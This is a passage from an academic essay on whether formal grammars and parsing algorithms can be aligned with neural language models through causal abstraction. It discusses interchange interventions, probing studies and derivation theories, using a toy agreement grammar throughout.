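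The agreement constraint H = V could have a specification like this, but there are several to choose from:

- If the constraint fails only when someone sets V, the result is the model V := H.
- If it fails only when someone sets H, the result is H := V.
- If it survives setting either variable alone, the result is the model with both equations.
- If it fails when someone sets either variable, neither has any effect on the other, as though a third variable had fixed both.

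This is a clean way to write a causal model that keeps the grammar's constraints recognisable. But it is a causal model only because of the specifications, and all four are compatible with the same grammar.

### A grammar as a causal model with two variables

There is a way out of the argument. Instead of treating the parts of a tree as variables, an investigator can treat the whole grammar as one mechanism. From the set R, define the function

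f(s) = {t : (s, t) is in R},

which takes a string and returns the set of all trees that the grammar assigns to it. Now let X be a variable whose value is a string, let Y be a variable whose value is a set of trees, and let the mechanism of Y be f. This is a perfectly good causal model. Supplying a string counts as an intervention on X, and the grammar determines the result every time.

Geiger and colleagues treat the behaviour of any AI system in this way, as an input variable that causes an output variable. By their definitions, the two-variable grammar is a causal abstraction of every system that returns the right trees for every string. The conclusion that a declarative grammar cannot be a causal abstraction of *anything* is therefore too strong, unless choosing strings as the input already adds something to the grammar. Arguably it does, because R could also be used to define a function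 from trees to strings, which would be closer to what a speaker has to compute, and nothing in R favours one function over the other.

Whichever way one decides that point, the two-variable model is little help in finding out how a network works. It has no variables between input and output to align with the network's internal states, so the test involves no interchange interventions on those states and only checks outputs. A network that parsed each sentence phrase by phrase and one that looked up the answers in an enormous table would both pass if their outputs were right. The test also could not distinguish a network that used the five-rule grammar with its shared letters from one that used the ten-rule version without them, since both versions assign the same trees.

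Geiger and colleagues make a similar criticism of LIME, a method that explains a complicated model by fitting a simpler one to its behaviour on inputs close to a given input. LIME gives the same explanation for any two models that behave identically, however different they are inside. The simpler model may have internal structure, such as the branches of a decision tree, but LIME never compares that structure with anything inside the complicated model. Similarly, if the only test of a grammar were whether f gives the right outputs, nothing would compare the grammar's rules and trees with the network's internals.

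Ignoring the network's internals also makes it harder to predict how it will handle new sentences. The function f covers infinitely many strings, and researchers can check only some of them. Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that finding an algorithm inside a network can give some confidence about its behavior on untested inputs. They cite work by Huang and colleagues in which locating causally meaningful variables helped predict how language models would behave on altered versions of a task. A two-variable model cannot help in this way because it has no variables to locate inside the network.

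### Probabilities, trees and verdicts

Even the two-variable model does not fit a language model directly, because the grammar returns trees and a language model returns probabilities. To align the two, an investigator needs to translate the probabilities into something that the grammar determines.

Language models do not output trees, so the obvious alternative is to compare the model with the grammar on the weaker question of whether a string is grammatical. Suppose we count strings above some probability as grammatical and the rest as ungrammatical. This cannot work if the grammar has no longest sentence and the model gives every string a nonzero probability. The probabilities of all strings add up to at most one, so only finitely many strings can be more probable than a given ungrammatical string. Since there are infinitely many grammatical strings, all but finitely many of them must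 be less probable than that ungrammatical one.

Limiting the length of the sentences does not solve the problem. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explain why with a simple theory of how text comes about. A writer chooses a message m and then either expresses it grammatically (g = 1) or makes an error (g = 0). The probability of a string s is

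P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) P(g | m) P(m), summed over all messages m and both values of g.

Hu and colleagues assume that each message has only one grammatical wording and that errors are rare. Let ε be the approximate probability of an error, and let K be the number of different errors that the writer could make at one point. If s is the grammatical wording of m, and s′ differs from it by one error, then approximately

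P(s) ≈ (1 − ε) P(m) and P(s′) ≈ (1 − ε)(ε/K) P(m),

counting only the cases in which the writer meant m. The grammatical string is more probable by a factor of K/ε, and the probability of the message cancels out. This is why researchers compare minimal pairs, which are sentences that differ in one grammatical respect and mean nearly the same. With unrelated sentences, the message does not cancel. If K/ε is 1,000, a botched version of a common message will still be more probable than a flawless version of a message that is a million times rarer. GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, gives the ungrammatical "the moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "the moons emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons.

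Hu and colleagues tested how well probability separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in five English collections, using GPT-2 and the much larger Llama-3-70B. They used raw probability and four scores adjusted for factors such as sentence length and word frequency. They measured separation by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one, where 0.5 means no separation and 1 is perfect. None of the five scores had an AUC above 0.75. On minimal pairs, the same models scored the grammatical sentence higher about 80% of the time.

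Critics of language models draw a different lesson from the overlap. Hu and colleagues quote Leivada and colleagues, who argue that people can judge a sentence without comparing it to another, so a model that needs the comparison is unlike a human speaker. Hu and colleagues reply that we should expect poor separation from any good model of text, whether or not it has learned the grammar. That is a good defence of language models, but the objection to the two-variable grammar still stands, because the grammar determines a verdict for each string on its own and string probability does not supply one.

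The verdict might be available inside the network instead. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, looked for it in 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. They averaged a model's final-layer vectors for a set of grammatical sentences, did the same for ungrammatical ones, and took the difference between the averages as a direction. They then classified new sentences by which side of a boundary along that direction their vectors fell on. Such a classifier is called a probe, and this is one of the simplest kinds.

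Li and Kim fitted the probes to examples from linguistics papers and a syntax textbook, and tested them on 67 sets of sentences illustrating particular grammatical phenomena. They counted a probe as successful on a set if it clearly beat probes fitted to shuffled labels. Success rates ranged from 13% for the smallest model to 94% for one of the largest. They also fitted probes to improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, so that a probe relying on probability would have learned to label improbable sentences grammatical. Accuracy fell by at most 3.2 percentage points in any model. The probes also detected some other properties that make sentences more acceptable, such as plausibility, but much less often.

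These results make it more plausible that large models represent something like the grammaticality of individual sentences. But the experiments did not alter the vectors, so they don't show whether the models use this information when they predict words. Grammaticality also carries much less information than a syntactic tree, since many grammars allow the same strings but assign them quite different structures.

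Investigators can avoid verdicts by using the output suggested earlier, which is whether "rust" or "rusts" is more probable after "the keys to the cabinet". This suits a language model, but those five words are not a sentence, so f assigns them no tree with S at the top. To get a prediction, the investigator has to ask which verb forms could come next in some sentence that begins this way. The toy grammar allows only "rust". The question is reasonable, but the investigator adds it, along with the decision to compare only those two probabilities.

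### What has to be added

The argument shows only that an investigator cannot treat the nodes of a grammar's trees as variables and intervene on them without further assumptions. The grammar needs a supplement that determines what each intervention does. The most familiar supplement is a parser, but if the tree's shape is already known, giving each constraint a direction is also enough.

An experiment tests the grammar together with its supplement. If an investigator changes the number of the noun phrase inside a network and the verb does not change, that result counts against the grammar combined with influence from noun to verb, but not against the same grammar combined with influence from verb to noun. It may also mean only that the investigator aligned the noun phrase with the wrong vectors. A positive result is weaker evidence for the grammar if a supplement could have produced it without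 the grammar. For example, a procedure that stores the number of the first noun and copies it to the verb would respond to a change in the stored number in the same way as a procedure that builds noun phrases. To get any evidence for the grammar, the investigator has to find interventions that affect the two procedures differently.

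## Aligning a parsing algorithm that uses the grammar

Unlike a grammar, a parser has intermediate results, so an investigator can change one and see what the parser does next. But many parsers can use the same grammar, and a change that makes sense in one may not make sense in another.

### Parsing as deduction

In *Principles and Implementation of Deductive Parsing*, Shieber, Schabes and Pereira (1994) divide parsing into logic and control, in the spirit of Kowalski's 1979 slogan. They describe a parser as a system that proves statements, called items, about a string of words. The item [NP, 0, 5] means that the words between positions 0 and 5 form a noun phrase. Position 0 is before the first word and position 5 is after the fifth, so the item is true of "the keys to the cabinet rust".

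The simplest of their systems has a single rule of inference:

from [B, i, j] and [C, j, k], infer [A, i, k], if the grammar contains the rule A → B C.

For example, a plural NP from 0 to 5 and a plural VP from 5 to 6 together prove [S, 0, 6], which means that the whole string is a sentence. Only the condition at the end depends on the grammar. Shieber and colleagues wrote one program that runs any system of this kind. The same program can parse a different language if it is given a different grammar, or run a different parsing algorithm if it is given different items and rules of inference.

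The rules of inference supply the direction of dependence that the grammar lacks, because a conclusion depends on its premises and not the other way round. The program also needs an order for its inferences, but a causal model can leave that order out because it does not affect which items depend on which.

### Two parsers in the middle of a sentence

A top-down parser starts from S and works towards the words. Its items list the categories still to come. In the notation of Shieber and colleagues, a dot comes before that list, and a number gives the position that the parser has reached. With "pl" for plural and "sg" for singular, the items that lead to the right tree for "the keys to the cabinet rust" begin like this:

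```
[• S, 0]                      start
[• NP[pl] VP[pl], 0]          apply the rule for S
[• D N[pl] PP VP[pl], 0]      apply the rule for NP
[• N[pl] PP VP[pl], 1]        read "the"
[• PP VP[pl], 2]              read "keys"
```

The parser has to choose a number for the sentence before it has read a noun, so it pursues both a singular and a plural version and drops the singular one when it reads "keys". It also keeps open the possibility that no PP follows.

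A shift-reduce parser works from the words towards S. Its items list the categories it has found so far, with the dot at the end:

```
[•, 0]                start
[D •, 1]              read "the"
[D N[pl] •, 2]        read "keys"
```

The shift-reduce parser could combine the determiner and the plural noun into an NP at once, but to build the right tree it has to wait for the PP. After these two words, it therefore has only a determiner and a noun, while the top-down parser already has a sentence under construction and a plural VP to look for. The two parsers therefore permit different interventions.

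| Change | Effect in the top-down parser | Effect in the shift-reduce parser |
|---|---|---|
| After "the keys", make the expected VP singular | The sentence must end in "rusts" | No such variable |
| After "the keys", delete the expected VP | "The keys to the cabinet" counts as a complete sentence | No such variable |
| After "the keys", make the stored noun singular | No such variable | The sentence must end in "rusts" |
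| Replace "keys" with "key" in the input | The sentence must end in "rusts" | The sentence must end in "rusts" |

The top-down parser's items contain only what is still to come, so it has no stored noun to change. A version that also recorded the tree built so far would store the noun, but changing it there would not affect the verb.

The most obvious experiment cannot distinguish the two parsers. If an investigator copies everything that a network has computed after "the key" into a run on "the keys to the cabinet", the network will switch to "rusts" whichever parser it works like. Deleting the expected VP is more informative. If a language model works top-down, there should be some part of its activations whose removal makes a full stop more probable after "the keys to the cabinet". A pure shift-reduce parser has nothing at that point whose removal would have this effect.

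### The chart as a causal model

The inference rule given earlier belongs to the CKY algorithm (also written CYK), named after Cocke, Kasami and Younger. The algorithm works out which categories each stretch of words can form, starting with single words and then longer stretches. It records the results in a table called a chart.

CKY accepts only rules that have exactly two categories, or a single word, on the right. Two of the toy grammar's five rules do not fit. The rule VP[n] → V[n] is easy to remove by listing "rust" and "rusts" as verb phrases directly. The rule NP[n] → D N[n] PP has three categories on the right, so it needs a new category, here X, to divide it in two:

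```
NP[n] → D X[n]
X[n]  → N[n] PP
```

The chart now gives a causal model. For all positions i < k, let C(i, k) be a variable whose value is the set of categories that the words between i and k can form. Its mechanism is

C(i, i+1) = {A : the grammar lists word i+1 as an A}

for single words, and

C(i, k) = {A : for some j between i and k, there is a rule A → L R with L in C(i, j) and R in C(j, k)}

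for longer spans. Every variable depends only on the variables for shorter spans inside it. The words are the input, and the string is a sentence if S is in the variable for the whole string.

"The keys to the cabinet rust" has 21 spans. Twelve of them have at least one category: the six single words and the six spans below.

| Span | Words | Value |
|---|---|---|
| C(0, 2) | the keys | {NP[pl]} |
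| C(3, 5) | the cabinet | {NP[sg]} |
| C(2, 5) | to the cabinet | {PP} |
| C(1, 5) | keys to the cabinet | {X[pl]} |
| C(0, 5) | the keys to the cabinet | {NP[pl]} |
| C(0, 6) | the keys to the cabinet rust | {S} |

Unlike the grammar, this model determines what happens when an investigator makes the noun phrase singular although its noun is "keys". The investigator sets C(0, 5) to {NP[sg]}. The variables for shorter spans keep their values, so the noun is still plural. C(0, 6) becomes empty, because a singular NP and a plural VP do not form a sentence. If the last word were "rusts", C(0, 6) would contain S. Setting the verb's variable, C(5, 6), can never change C(0, 5), because influence runs only from shorter spans to longer ones.

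The new category, X, is a second addition to the grammar. The three-part rule could instead have become Y[n] → D N[n] and NP[n] → Y[n] PP, which groups the determiner with the noun first, and the original rule gives no reason to prefer either version. The two versions accept the same strings, but interventions affect them differently. In the version with X, emptying C(0, 2) has no effect on this sentence, because "the keys" is not a unit in its tree, while emptying C(1, 5) makes the sentence ungrammatical. In the version with Y, emptying C(0, 2) makes the sentence ungrammatical, and C(1, 5) is already empty.

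Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, point out that this kind of algorithm includes many procedures. The inner steps can run in almost any order, and the number of ways to divide long rules in two grows at least exponentially with the length of the string. They conclude that it is hard to say which version a network follows. Causal abstraction reduces the problem because procedures that fill in the same chart in different orders count as the same causal model, but it still distinguishes between different ways of dividing the rules.

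### Covering grammars and strong competence

The grammar with X is not the competence grammar, since it assigns different trees, but a parser can still use it in the competence grammar's place. Berwick and Weinberg describe this relation with a notion from the study of programming languages. One grammar covers another if both generate the same strings and a simple translation turns the first grammar's parses into the second's. Here, the translation replaces each use of NP → D X with NP → D N PP, and each use of X → N PP with nothing. Because each rule always has the same translation, a parser can translate as it goes along. Berwick and Weinberg require the translation to be simple because otherwise any grammar could cover any other that generates the same strings.

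Covering grammars can keep a top-down parser from looping forever. Many grammars of English contain a rule such as NP → NP PP, which such a parser can apply repeatedly without ever reading a word. In the 1960s, Susumu Kuno worked out ways to rewrite these grammars for a parser at Harvard while keeping the original trees recoverable. Anton Nijholt later proved that every context-free grammar without rules that produce nothing has a cover in which the right-hand side of each rule begins with a word. Berwick and Weinberg think people might also parse with one grammar and recover the structures of another for interpretation.

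If this is possible in people, it is possible in networks, so finding that a network represents "keys to the cabinet" as a unit would not refute a competence grammar in which it is not a unit. But the grammar would not gain support just because an investigator can translate the network's structure into the grammar's tree. The network itself would have to carry out the translation, and some later activations would have to match that tree.

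Other linguists want a closer fit between the grammar and the processor. The strong competence hypothesis of Joan Bresnan and Ronald Kaplan holds that a model of language use should contain the competence grammar, and that the processor should use it directly. Steedman (1992), in *Grammars and Processors*, defends an extreme version, the strict competence hypothesis, on which the structures the processor builds correspond one to one to the constituents the grammar permits. His main reason is that children learn language fast, and every complication in the relation between grammar and processor gives a theory of learning or evolution more to explain.

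The strict hypothesis excludes X unless the grammar contains X. It also excludes an item such as [• PP VP[pl], 2], because the PP and VP still to come do not form a constituent. A parser that uses such items can still satisfy the strong hypothesis, since it applies the grammar's rules. Steedman points out that a processor may violate strict competence if it has access to a fragment like "Harry found", which has a subject and a verb but no object. He solves this by changing the grammar. In the combinatory grammars he favours, many such fragments are constituents, which would also explain why "and" can join them, as in "the porter found and the guest lost the key".

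For networks, the hypotheses are best read as predictions about which variables an investigator will find. Steedman's argument from economy gives them limited support here, because it concerns how children learn and how the language faculty evolved. A network trained on far more words than any child hears might have a less direct relation between grammar and processing.

### What predicting the next word requires

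Neither a CKY chart nor a shift-reduce parser predicts the next word by itself. After "the keys to the cabinet", both contain a plural noun phrase but nothing about what must follow. A shift-reduce parser reads "rusts" just as it would read "rust", and only then fails to combine the verb phrase with the noun phrase. A language model has to give "rust" a higher probability than "rusts" before it reads the verb.

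This takes a parser that works from left to right, keeps track of what may come next, and has probabilities attached to its rules. The prefix probability of some words is the total probability of all sentences that begin with them. The probability of a next word w is then

P(w | w₁ … w_k) = P(w₁ … w_k w …) / P(w₁ … w_k …),

where the dots at the end stand for any continuation, including none.

Suppose that in the toy grammar singular and plural are equally likely, both nouns are equally likely, and a noun phrase contains a PP with probability p. The prefix "the keys to the cabinet" then has probability ½ · p · ½ · ½ · ½ = p/16, where the factors are, in order, the probabilities of a plural subject, a PP, the noun "keys", a singular noun phrase after "to", and the noun "cabinet". If the inner noun phrase ends there, which has probability 1 − p, the next word is "rust". If it contains a PP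 of its own, which has probability p, the next word is "to". The probability of "rusts" is zero.

The algorithm Jay Earley published in 1970 has suitable items. Shieber and colleagues present it as a natural combination of top-down and bottom-up parsing, because its items record both what the parser has found and what it has yet to find. After "the keys to the cabinet", one item is [0, S → NP[pl] • VP[pl], 5], which means that a sentence began at position 0, its plural subject ends at position 5, and a plural VP must follow. With probabilities added, such a parser can compute prefix probabilities. Earley's algorithm is a more promising candidate than CKY for alignment with a language model. If the words so far are ambiguous, the prediction depends on all their possible analyses, so the high-level variables should hold weights for several analyses instead of a single partial tree.

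### What probes have found

The main experiments on parsing in transformers date from 2022 to 2024 and used models very small by current standards. Most relied on probes, which can detect a parser's intermediate results in the activations but, as in Li and Kim's experiments, cannot show that the network uses them.

*Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?* (Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues, 2023) studies models that predict a hidden word from the words on both sides of it. The relevant algorithm for this task is the inside-outside algorithm rather than a left-to-right parser. It computes the probability that a category produces the words in a span, and combines this with the probability of everything around the span. The paper proves that this algorithm predicts hidden words as well as possible when a probabilistic grammar has generated the text, and that a transformer can carry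 it out, at least for sentences up to a fixed length.

Size is a problem for this proof. For a grammar of English with 1,600 categories and sentences of 25 words, the construction needs about 1,600 attention operations in each layer and vectors with 80,000 entries. BERT, a standard model of this type, has 12 and 768. By ignoring rare categories and compressing the others, Zhao and colleagues got down to 15 attention operations per layer. The reduced algorithm scored 71% on finding the phrases in real English sentences, compared with 79% for the full version. (The score, F1, combines the share of proposed phrases that are correct with the share of correct phrases found.)

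They then trained models on sentences generated from the English grammar, which have realistic syntax but make no sense, so that a probe could not use meaning to predict the trees. A linear probe of a 12-layer model scored 71% at recovering the phrases, compared with 82% for the full algorithm. Probes given only the model's input vectors scored below 41%. They also trained probes to predict the probability that the inside-outside algorithm assigns to a given span being a phrase. The correlation was 0.93 for two-word spans and 0.77 for ten-word spans when the probe was a small neural network, and 0.88 and 0.51 when it was linear.

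These results make it likely that the models contained a good deal of information about phrases, but they are weaker evidence that the models used the algorithm. The probability that a span is a phrase follows from the grammar and the sentence, so every correct method of computing it gives the same numbers. To find out whether a network computes the values for long spans from those for short ones, an investigator would have to change a short span's value and see whether the long span's value changed too. Zhao and colleagues left the extension to next-word prediction for later work.

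Allen-Zhu and Li studied next-word prediction in networks the size of the smallest GPT-2. They invented grammars that are much harder to parse locally than English. The hardest have seven levels, with only three symbols on most levels, and generate strings of up to 729 symbols. They trained the networks on the strings alone, without the trees, and then used a linear probe to identify the phrase that each symbol belonged to at each level. The table gives the probe's accuracy, in per cent, for the hardest grammar.

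| Network | Lowest phrases | 2nd level up | 3rd | 4th | Highest phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 design | 100 | 97.6 | 94.3 | 88.4 | 85.9 |
| With attention to relative positions | 100 | 97.5 | 94.8 | 92.9 | 93.5 |
| With fixed, uniform attention | 100 | 98.2 | 95.8 | 93.2 | 93.5 |
| Untrained network | 71.3 | 49.9 | 44.6 | 59.1 | 68.6 |

This probe could use the activations at every position in the string, including later ones. But at the last symbol of a phrase, the activations at or right next to that position were enough to identify the phrase. The last symbol is the earliest point at which a left-to-right parser could have completed the phrase.

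Allen-Zhu and Li also found that, after they subtracted the average attention for each distance, the last symbol of a phrase attends especially strongly to the last symbols of neighbouring phrases. A network that implements a chart parser would need a similar pattern, because to join a phrase from i to j with one from j to k, it has to fetch at position k the result it stored at j. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that the networks use a method resembling dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by storing the answers to smaller ones. CKY is an example of dynamic programming.

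In the network in the table's third row, attention is a fixed average over earlier symbols, so it cannot pick out the ends of phrases. Yet the probe identified phrases about as accurately in this network as in any of the others. Information about phrases can therefore be present without attention from one phrase's end to another's. Such attention may still improve predictions. On the hardest grammar, the network with fixed attention deviated more from the true next-symbol probabilities than the one with relative positions (0.00112 against 0.00043, where zero is perfect), although less than the original design (0.00455). Finding out what attention between phrase ends does would require disrupting it and checking which predictions fail.

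The more recent theoretical paper *Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* (2026) argues that patterns among nearby symbols are enough for deep networks to learn to parse languages whose trees all have the same depth, as Allen-Zhu and Li's do. This makes it more plausible that ordinary training leads to parsing, but it doesn't show which parser a given language model has learned.

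### Changing a network's parse state

Eisape and colleagues (2022) went beyond probing in *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models*. Their probes are based on a parser that links words directly to one another instead of building phrases, so "the" depends on "keys" and "keys" on "rust". The parser keeps partial structures in a stack. Its three actions are to link the top two in one direction, to link them in the other, and to leave them unlinked and generate another word. One of the probes computes a probability for each action from the network's vectors for two words.

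The probes helped predict which continuation a model would treat as more probable after an ambiguous beginning. Eisape and colleagues then steered the model's behaviour by altering its activations to change the parse state that the probes detected. For instance, "The porter noticed the key" could end there, with "the key" as the object of "noticed", or continue with "was missing", making "the key" the subject of a new clause. Pushing a model towards the first analysis should make a full stop more likely, and pushing it towards the second should make "was" more likely.

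This is better evidence than a probe's accuracy, because it connects the parse state to the predictions. But steering a model is easier than matching an algorithm step by step. An alteration that changes the probe's output may also change other information that affects the next word, such as which words often follow "noticed". The experiment also gives little support to a grammar like the toy one, because this parser has no noun phrases, verb phrases or agreement rule.

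Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, started from the network rather than from a parser. They studied garden-path sentences, whose beginnings lead readers to an analysis that later turns out to be wrong. To find out what decides between the possible continuations, they used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of the important features concerned syntactic structure, but some reflected syntactically irrelevant rules of thumb. Most of the active features supported one reading, while others supported the alternative. The models did not reuse the same features when they were later asked questions about the sentences.

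One would expect features for both readings from a parser that keeps several analyses with different weights, and their presence is evidence against a parser that commits to one. The rules of thumb suggest that any parser will be at most an approximate abstraction of these models. The last finding is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that interpretation depends on the structure parsing supplies, because the structure computed while reading should then have helped the models answer the questions. Hanna and Mueller also trained the action probes of Eisape and colleagues on Pythia-70m, a small open language model, so they could examine the same network with both methods.

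### Alignments that fit any algorithm

A successful alignment proves less when the alignment is more flexible. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an alignment may transform each layer's activations by any reversible function, a network that solves a task implements every algorithm for that task, under mild conditions. The possible inputs must be countable, as strings are. Every layer must preserve all the information about the input and be able to lead to every output, and the network must be large enough for the algorithm's steps to fit into its layers in the right order. A language model that always chose the right verb would then implement both the top-down parser and the shift-reduce parser. In one experiment, the task was to name the person who receives something, after a sentence that mentions two people. Even untrained Pythia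 models, with random weights, reached almost 100% interchange intervention accuracy on new examples when the alignment was flexible and non-linear. Only a fully trained model came close with linear alignments.

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem and still define implementation in this permissive way, but they deny that every true claim of implementation is a good explanation. A good explanation, they argue, helps to predict behaviour on untested inputs. The alignments in the proof do not help with this, and Sutter and colleagues themselves describe them as an extreme form of overfitting. Some are also very hard to find. For an algorithm that stores the first shape in the hierarchical equality task and then computes the answer in one step, a ten-layer alignment network achieved only about 50%, on a task with two possible answers. Geiger, Harding and Icard think that linear alignments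 are partly justified because later parts of a network can easily read information in that form, but they expect the right restriction to vary between systems and tasks. For parsers, their reply suggests a demanding test, which is to fit the alignment on sentences with one prepositional phrase and then check it on sentences with two or three.

### Whether the grammar or the parser gets the credit

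Suppose a language model passes that test, and parts of its activations match the items of Earley's parser in sentences of many new kinds. The parser uses the grammar, but could do so in two ways. In *Psychological and Computational Models of Sentence Processing*, Pereplyotchik explains that a system that parses by deduction may store the grammar's rules as axioms and consult them, or it may store no rules and be built to move from premises to conclusions as the rules require. Both systems compute the same items, so we cannot tell them apart by intervening on the items. We also cannot distinguish the five-rule grammar from its ten-rule version this way.

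A successful alignment would still support the grammar against rivals that have no phrases. The toy grammar is too small to show this, because copying the first noun's number always gives the right verb. But English has sentences like "near the cabinets the key rusts". If the grammar includes a rule for them, a parser predicts that changing the number of "the key" inside the network will change the verb and changing the number of "the cabinets" will not, while the copying procedure predicts the opposite.

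A further test would move a noun phrase from one role to another. The grammar uses one category for the noun phrase after "to" and for the subject. If the network does too, replacing the activations for the subject "the key" with those for "the cabinets" after "to" in another sentence should make the verb plural. Causal abstraction does not require this, because the alignment may translate the activations for each span differently. A network could pass every ordinary interchange test while storing the number of subjects in one form and the number of other noun phrases in another. If the exchange worked across roles, it would support treating these phrases as a single category, as the grammar does, a generalization that goes beyond what any particular parser needs.

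When an alignment fails, it is also hard to tell which assumption was wrong. Berwick and Weinberg recommend keeping the competence grammar fixed at first and changing the assumptions about the machine, then trying other covering grammars, and only then other competence grammars. They were writing about people, and they reasoned that linguists know much more about grammar than anyone knows about how the brain processes language. With a language model the situation is nearly reversed, since researchers can inspect every weight and every step of the calculation. They therefore have less reason to keep the grammar fixed, and each additional parser or covering grammar they try increases the chance that one will fit by accident.

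## Treating the steps of a derivation as causal variables

An investigator would not need to choose a parser if the grammar's own derivations were the steps a network takes. Each rule application would be a variable, and an intervention would change the output of one rule and let the derivation continue from there. This would require the rules to match the network's operations more closely than Chomsky, who denied that derivations describe mental processes, claimed they match those of speakers.

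### Grades of type transparency

Type transparency is the hypothesis that the organisation of a parser closely mirrors the rules and structures of the grammar. Berwick and Weinberg point out that "closely" can mean several things. Their examples involve transformations, rules that turn one tree into another. In the grammars of the 1960s, a transformation derived "the key was lost by the porter" from a structure like that of "the porter lost the key". The structure before any transformations is called the deep structure, and the structure after them is called the surface structure.

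| Grade | What the parser has to preserve | What an investigator should find in a network |
|---|---|---|
| Isomorphism | Every step of the derivation, one for one | A separate state for each step |
| Order-preserving homomorphism | Every distinction between steps, and which derivations are longer | A separate state for each step, perhaps with other states in between |
| Rule types | The differences between types of rule | Different kinds of operation for different types of rule |
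| Levels of representation | The deep and surface structures | Those structures, reached by any route |

On the strictest reading, the parser performs exactly four operations on a sentence whose derivation has four transformations. On the second reading, a five-step derivation might take seven or eight operations, but a longer derivation must still take more operations than a shorter one. The linguist Joan Bresnan defended the third reading in 1978. The psychologists Jerry Fodor, Thomas Bever and Merrill Garrett arrived at the fourth.

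Using derivation steps as causal variables requires one of the two stricter grades. The difference between these two matters less under causal abstraction, because an alignment can assign many activations to one variable and leave other activations out. A network that takes eight steps could still match a grammar that takes five.

### Four orders for one tree

The five rule applications behind "the keys to the cabinet rust" can occur in four orders. Named after the phrase that each step expands, they are:

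```
S, VP, subject NP, PP, inner NP
S, subject NP, VP, PP, inner NP
S, subject NP, PP, VP, inner NP
S, subject NP, PP, inner NP, VP
```

If an investigator makes each numbered step a variable and changes the third one, this changes the subject in the first order, the verb phrase in the second, and the prepositional phrase in the other two. The effect of the third step therefore depends on which of the four causal models is used. The investigator can choose one order by convention. For example, always expanding the leftmost phrase gives the last order in the list, and always expanding the rightmost gives the first. But nothing in the grammar supports that choice.

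A better solution is to make the nodes of the tree the variables and keep only the ordering that all four derivations share. This is a partial order, meaning that some pairs of nodes are ordered and others are not. S comes before every other node, for example, but the verb phrase can come before or after the PP.

Hunter recommends thinking of a derivation as a tree that records which pieces come from which others, without placing them in time. Such a tree is as static as the trees in a theory that has no derivations. For a grammar like the toy one, it has the same shape as the structural description. Hunter says the two readings of the rules, as steps and as conditions on finished trees, are barely distinguishable as hypotheses about the mind.

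When a grammar has transformations, derivation trees contain more information than surface trees. In Miller and Chomsky's 1963 analysis, "John is easy to please" and "John is eager to please" have surface trees of the same shape, but the first comes from a clause in which someone pleases John and the second from a clause in which John pleases someone. Hunter argues that this theory can explain how people understand the two sentences only if they grasp the whole derivation. An investigator could look for the underlying clause in a network, replace it with the one from the other sentence, and check whether the network changes its answer to "Who does the pleasing?" An alignment that covered only the surface tree would have no variable for this difference.

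### Which way the arrows run

A partial order of nodes becomes a causal model only when each node has a mechanism. Theories of grammar build trees in different directions. Rewriting, the method described so far, builds a tree from the root to the leaves. The rule for S selects a number, singular or plural, and passes it down to both the subject and the verb phrase. Many current theories build a tree from the leaves to the root, using an operation called Merge that combines two pieces into a larger one. Other theories build sentences from left to right.

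The choice affects what happens when someone makes the subject NP of "the keys to the cabinet rust" singular:

| Direction | Noun | Verb | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root to leaves | "key" | "rust" | "The key to the cabinet rust" |
| Leaves to root | "keys" | "rust" | The subject and the verb phrase cannot form a sentence |
| Left to right | "keys" | "rusts" | "The keys to the cabinet rusts" |

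In the root-to-leaves model, the subject and the verb agree because both get their number from S, so changing one does not affect the other. In the leaves-to-root model, as in the CKY chart, the mismatch appears only when the two phrases are combined. Some theories that use Merge have the verb take its number from the subject at that point, and they would predict "rusts". The left-to-right model is the only one in which the subject's number always determines which verb comes next.

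A language model that reads "the keys to the cabinet" is given the nouns as input, so changing its representation of the subject cannot turn "keys" into "key". The root-to-leaves model therefore doesn't describe how the language model reads. It could still describe how the language model writes, if the language model selects a plural subject before producing "keys".

Phillips (1996), in *Order and Structure*, argues that grammars build sentences strictly from left to right, as required by a principle called Merge Right. Phillips uses this principle to explain why linguists' tests for which words form a phrase often give contradictory results. On this account, a group of words can be a phrase at one stage and stop being one later, so the result of a test depends on when it applies.

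In the toy grammar, for example, a left-to-right derivation can build a complete noun phrase after "the keys" with the rule NP[n] → D N[n]. When "to" arrives, the derivation has to replace that phrase with one built by NP[n] → D N[n] PP, in which "the keys" is not a phrase. A causal model of this process needs separate variables for the subject after two words and the subject after five. Transformers suit such a model well because they compute separate activations for each position.

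Phillips and Lewis later changed "strictly" to "roughly". Readers often seem to create a position for a word before the word arrives. In a language such as Japanese, where the verb comes last, a speaker may have to create the verb's position before finishing the phrases that precede it.

In a transformer that predicts the next word, influence runs from left to right by design, so finding it is no evidence for Phillips's theory. Temporary phrases would be better evidence. For example, an investigator could look for a complete noun phrase above "keys" that affects the model's predictions at that point but no longer has the same role after "to".

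### The derivational theory of complexity

In the 1960s, psychologists tried to find out whether people carry out derivations step by step. They could not alter the steps themselves, so they measured time and memory. Their hypothesis became known as the derivational theory of complexity, and Berwick and Weinberg trace it to work by Chomsky and Miller in 1963. It combines three assumptions:

1. The transformational grammar of the time is correct, and people who parse a sentence recover both its deep structure and its surface structure.
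2. Each grammatical operation corresponds to an operation of the parser.
3. The parser performs one operation at a time, and each takes one unit of time.

The time needed to parse a sentence is then proportional to the number of rules in its derivation. A passive sentence should take one unit longer than the corresponding active one, because its derivation has an extra transformation.

Early results were encouraging. Miller and McKean (1964), in *A chronometric study of some relations between sentences*, measured how long people needed to convert one type of sentence into another. Fortis (2023), in *Generative complexity and psycholinguistics*, a history of this research, reports that the time needed to make a sentence both negative and passive was about the sum of the times for each change alone. But Miller and McKean found that changes to the verb construction all took about the same time,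 with no sign that the times added up. The experiment also tested parsing only indirectly, because people who can make such changes on request may not make them when they read a sentence.

In 1965, Savin and Perchonock measured memory instead and found that sentences with more transformations left people less capacity to remember other things.

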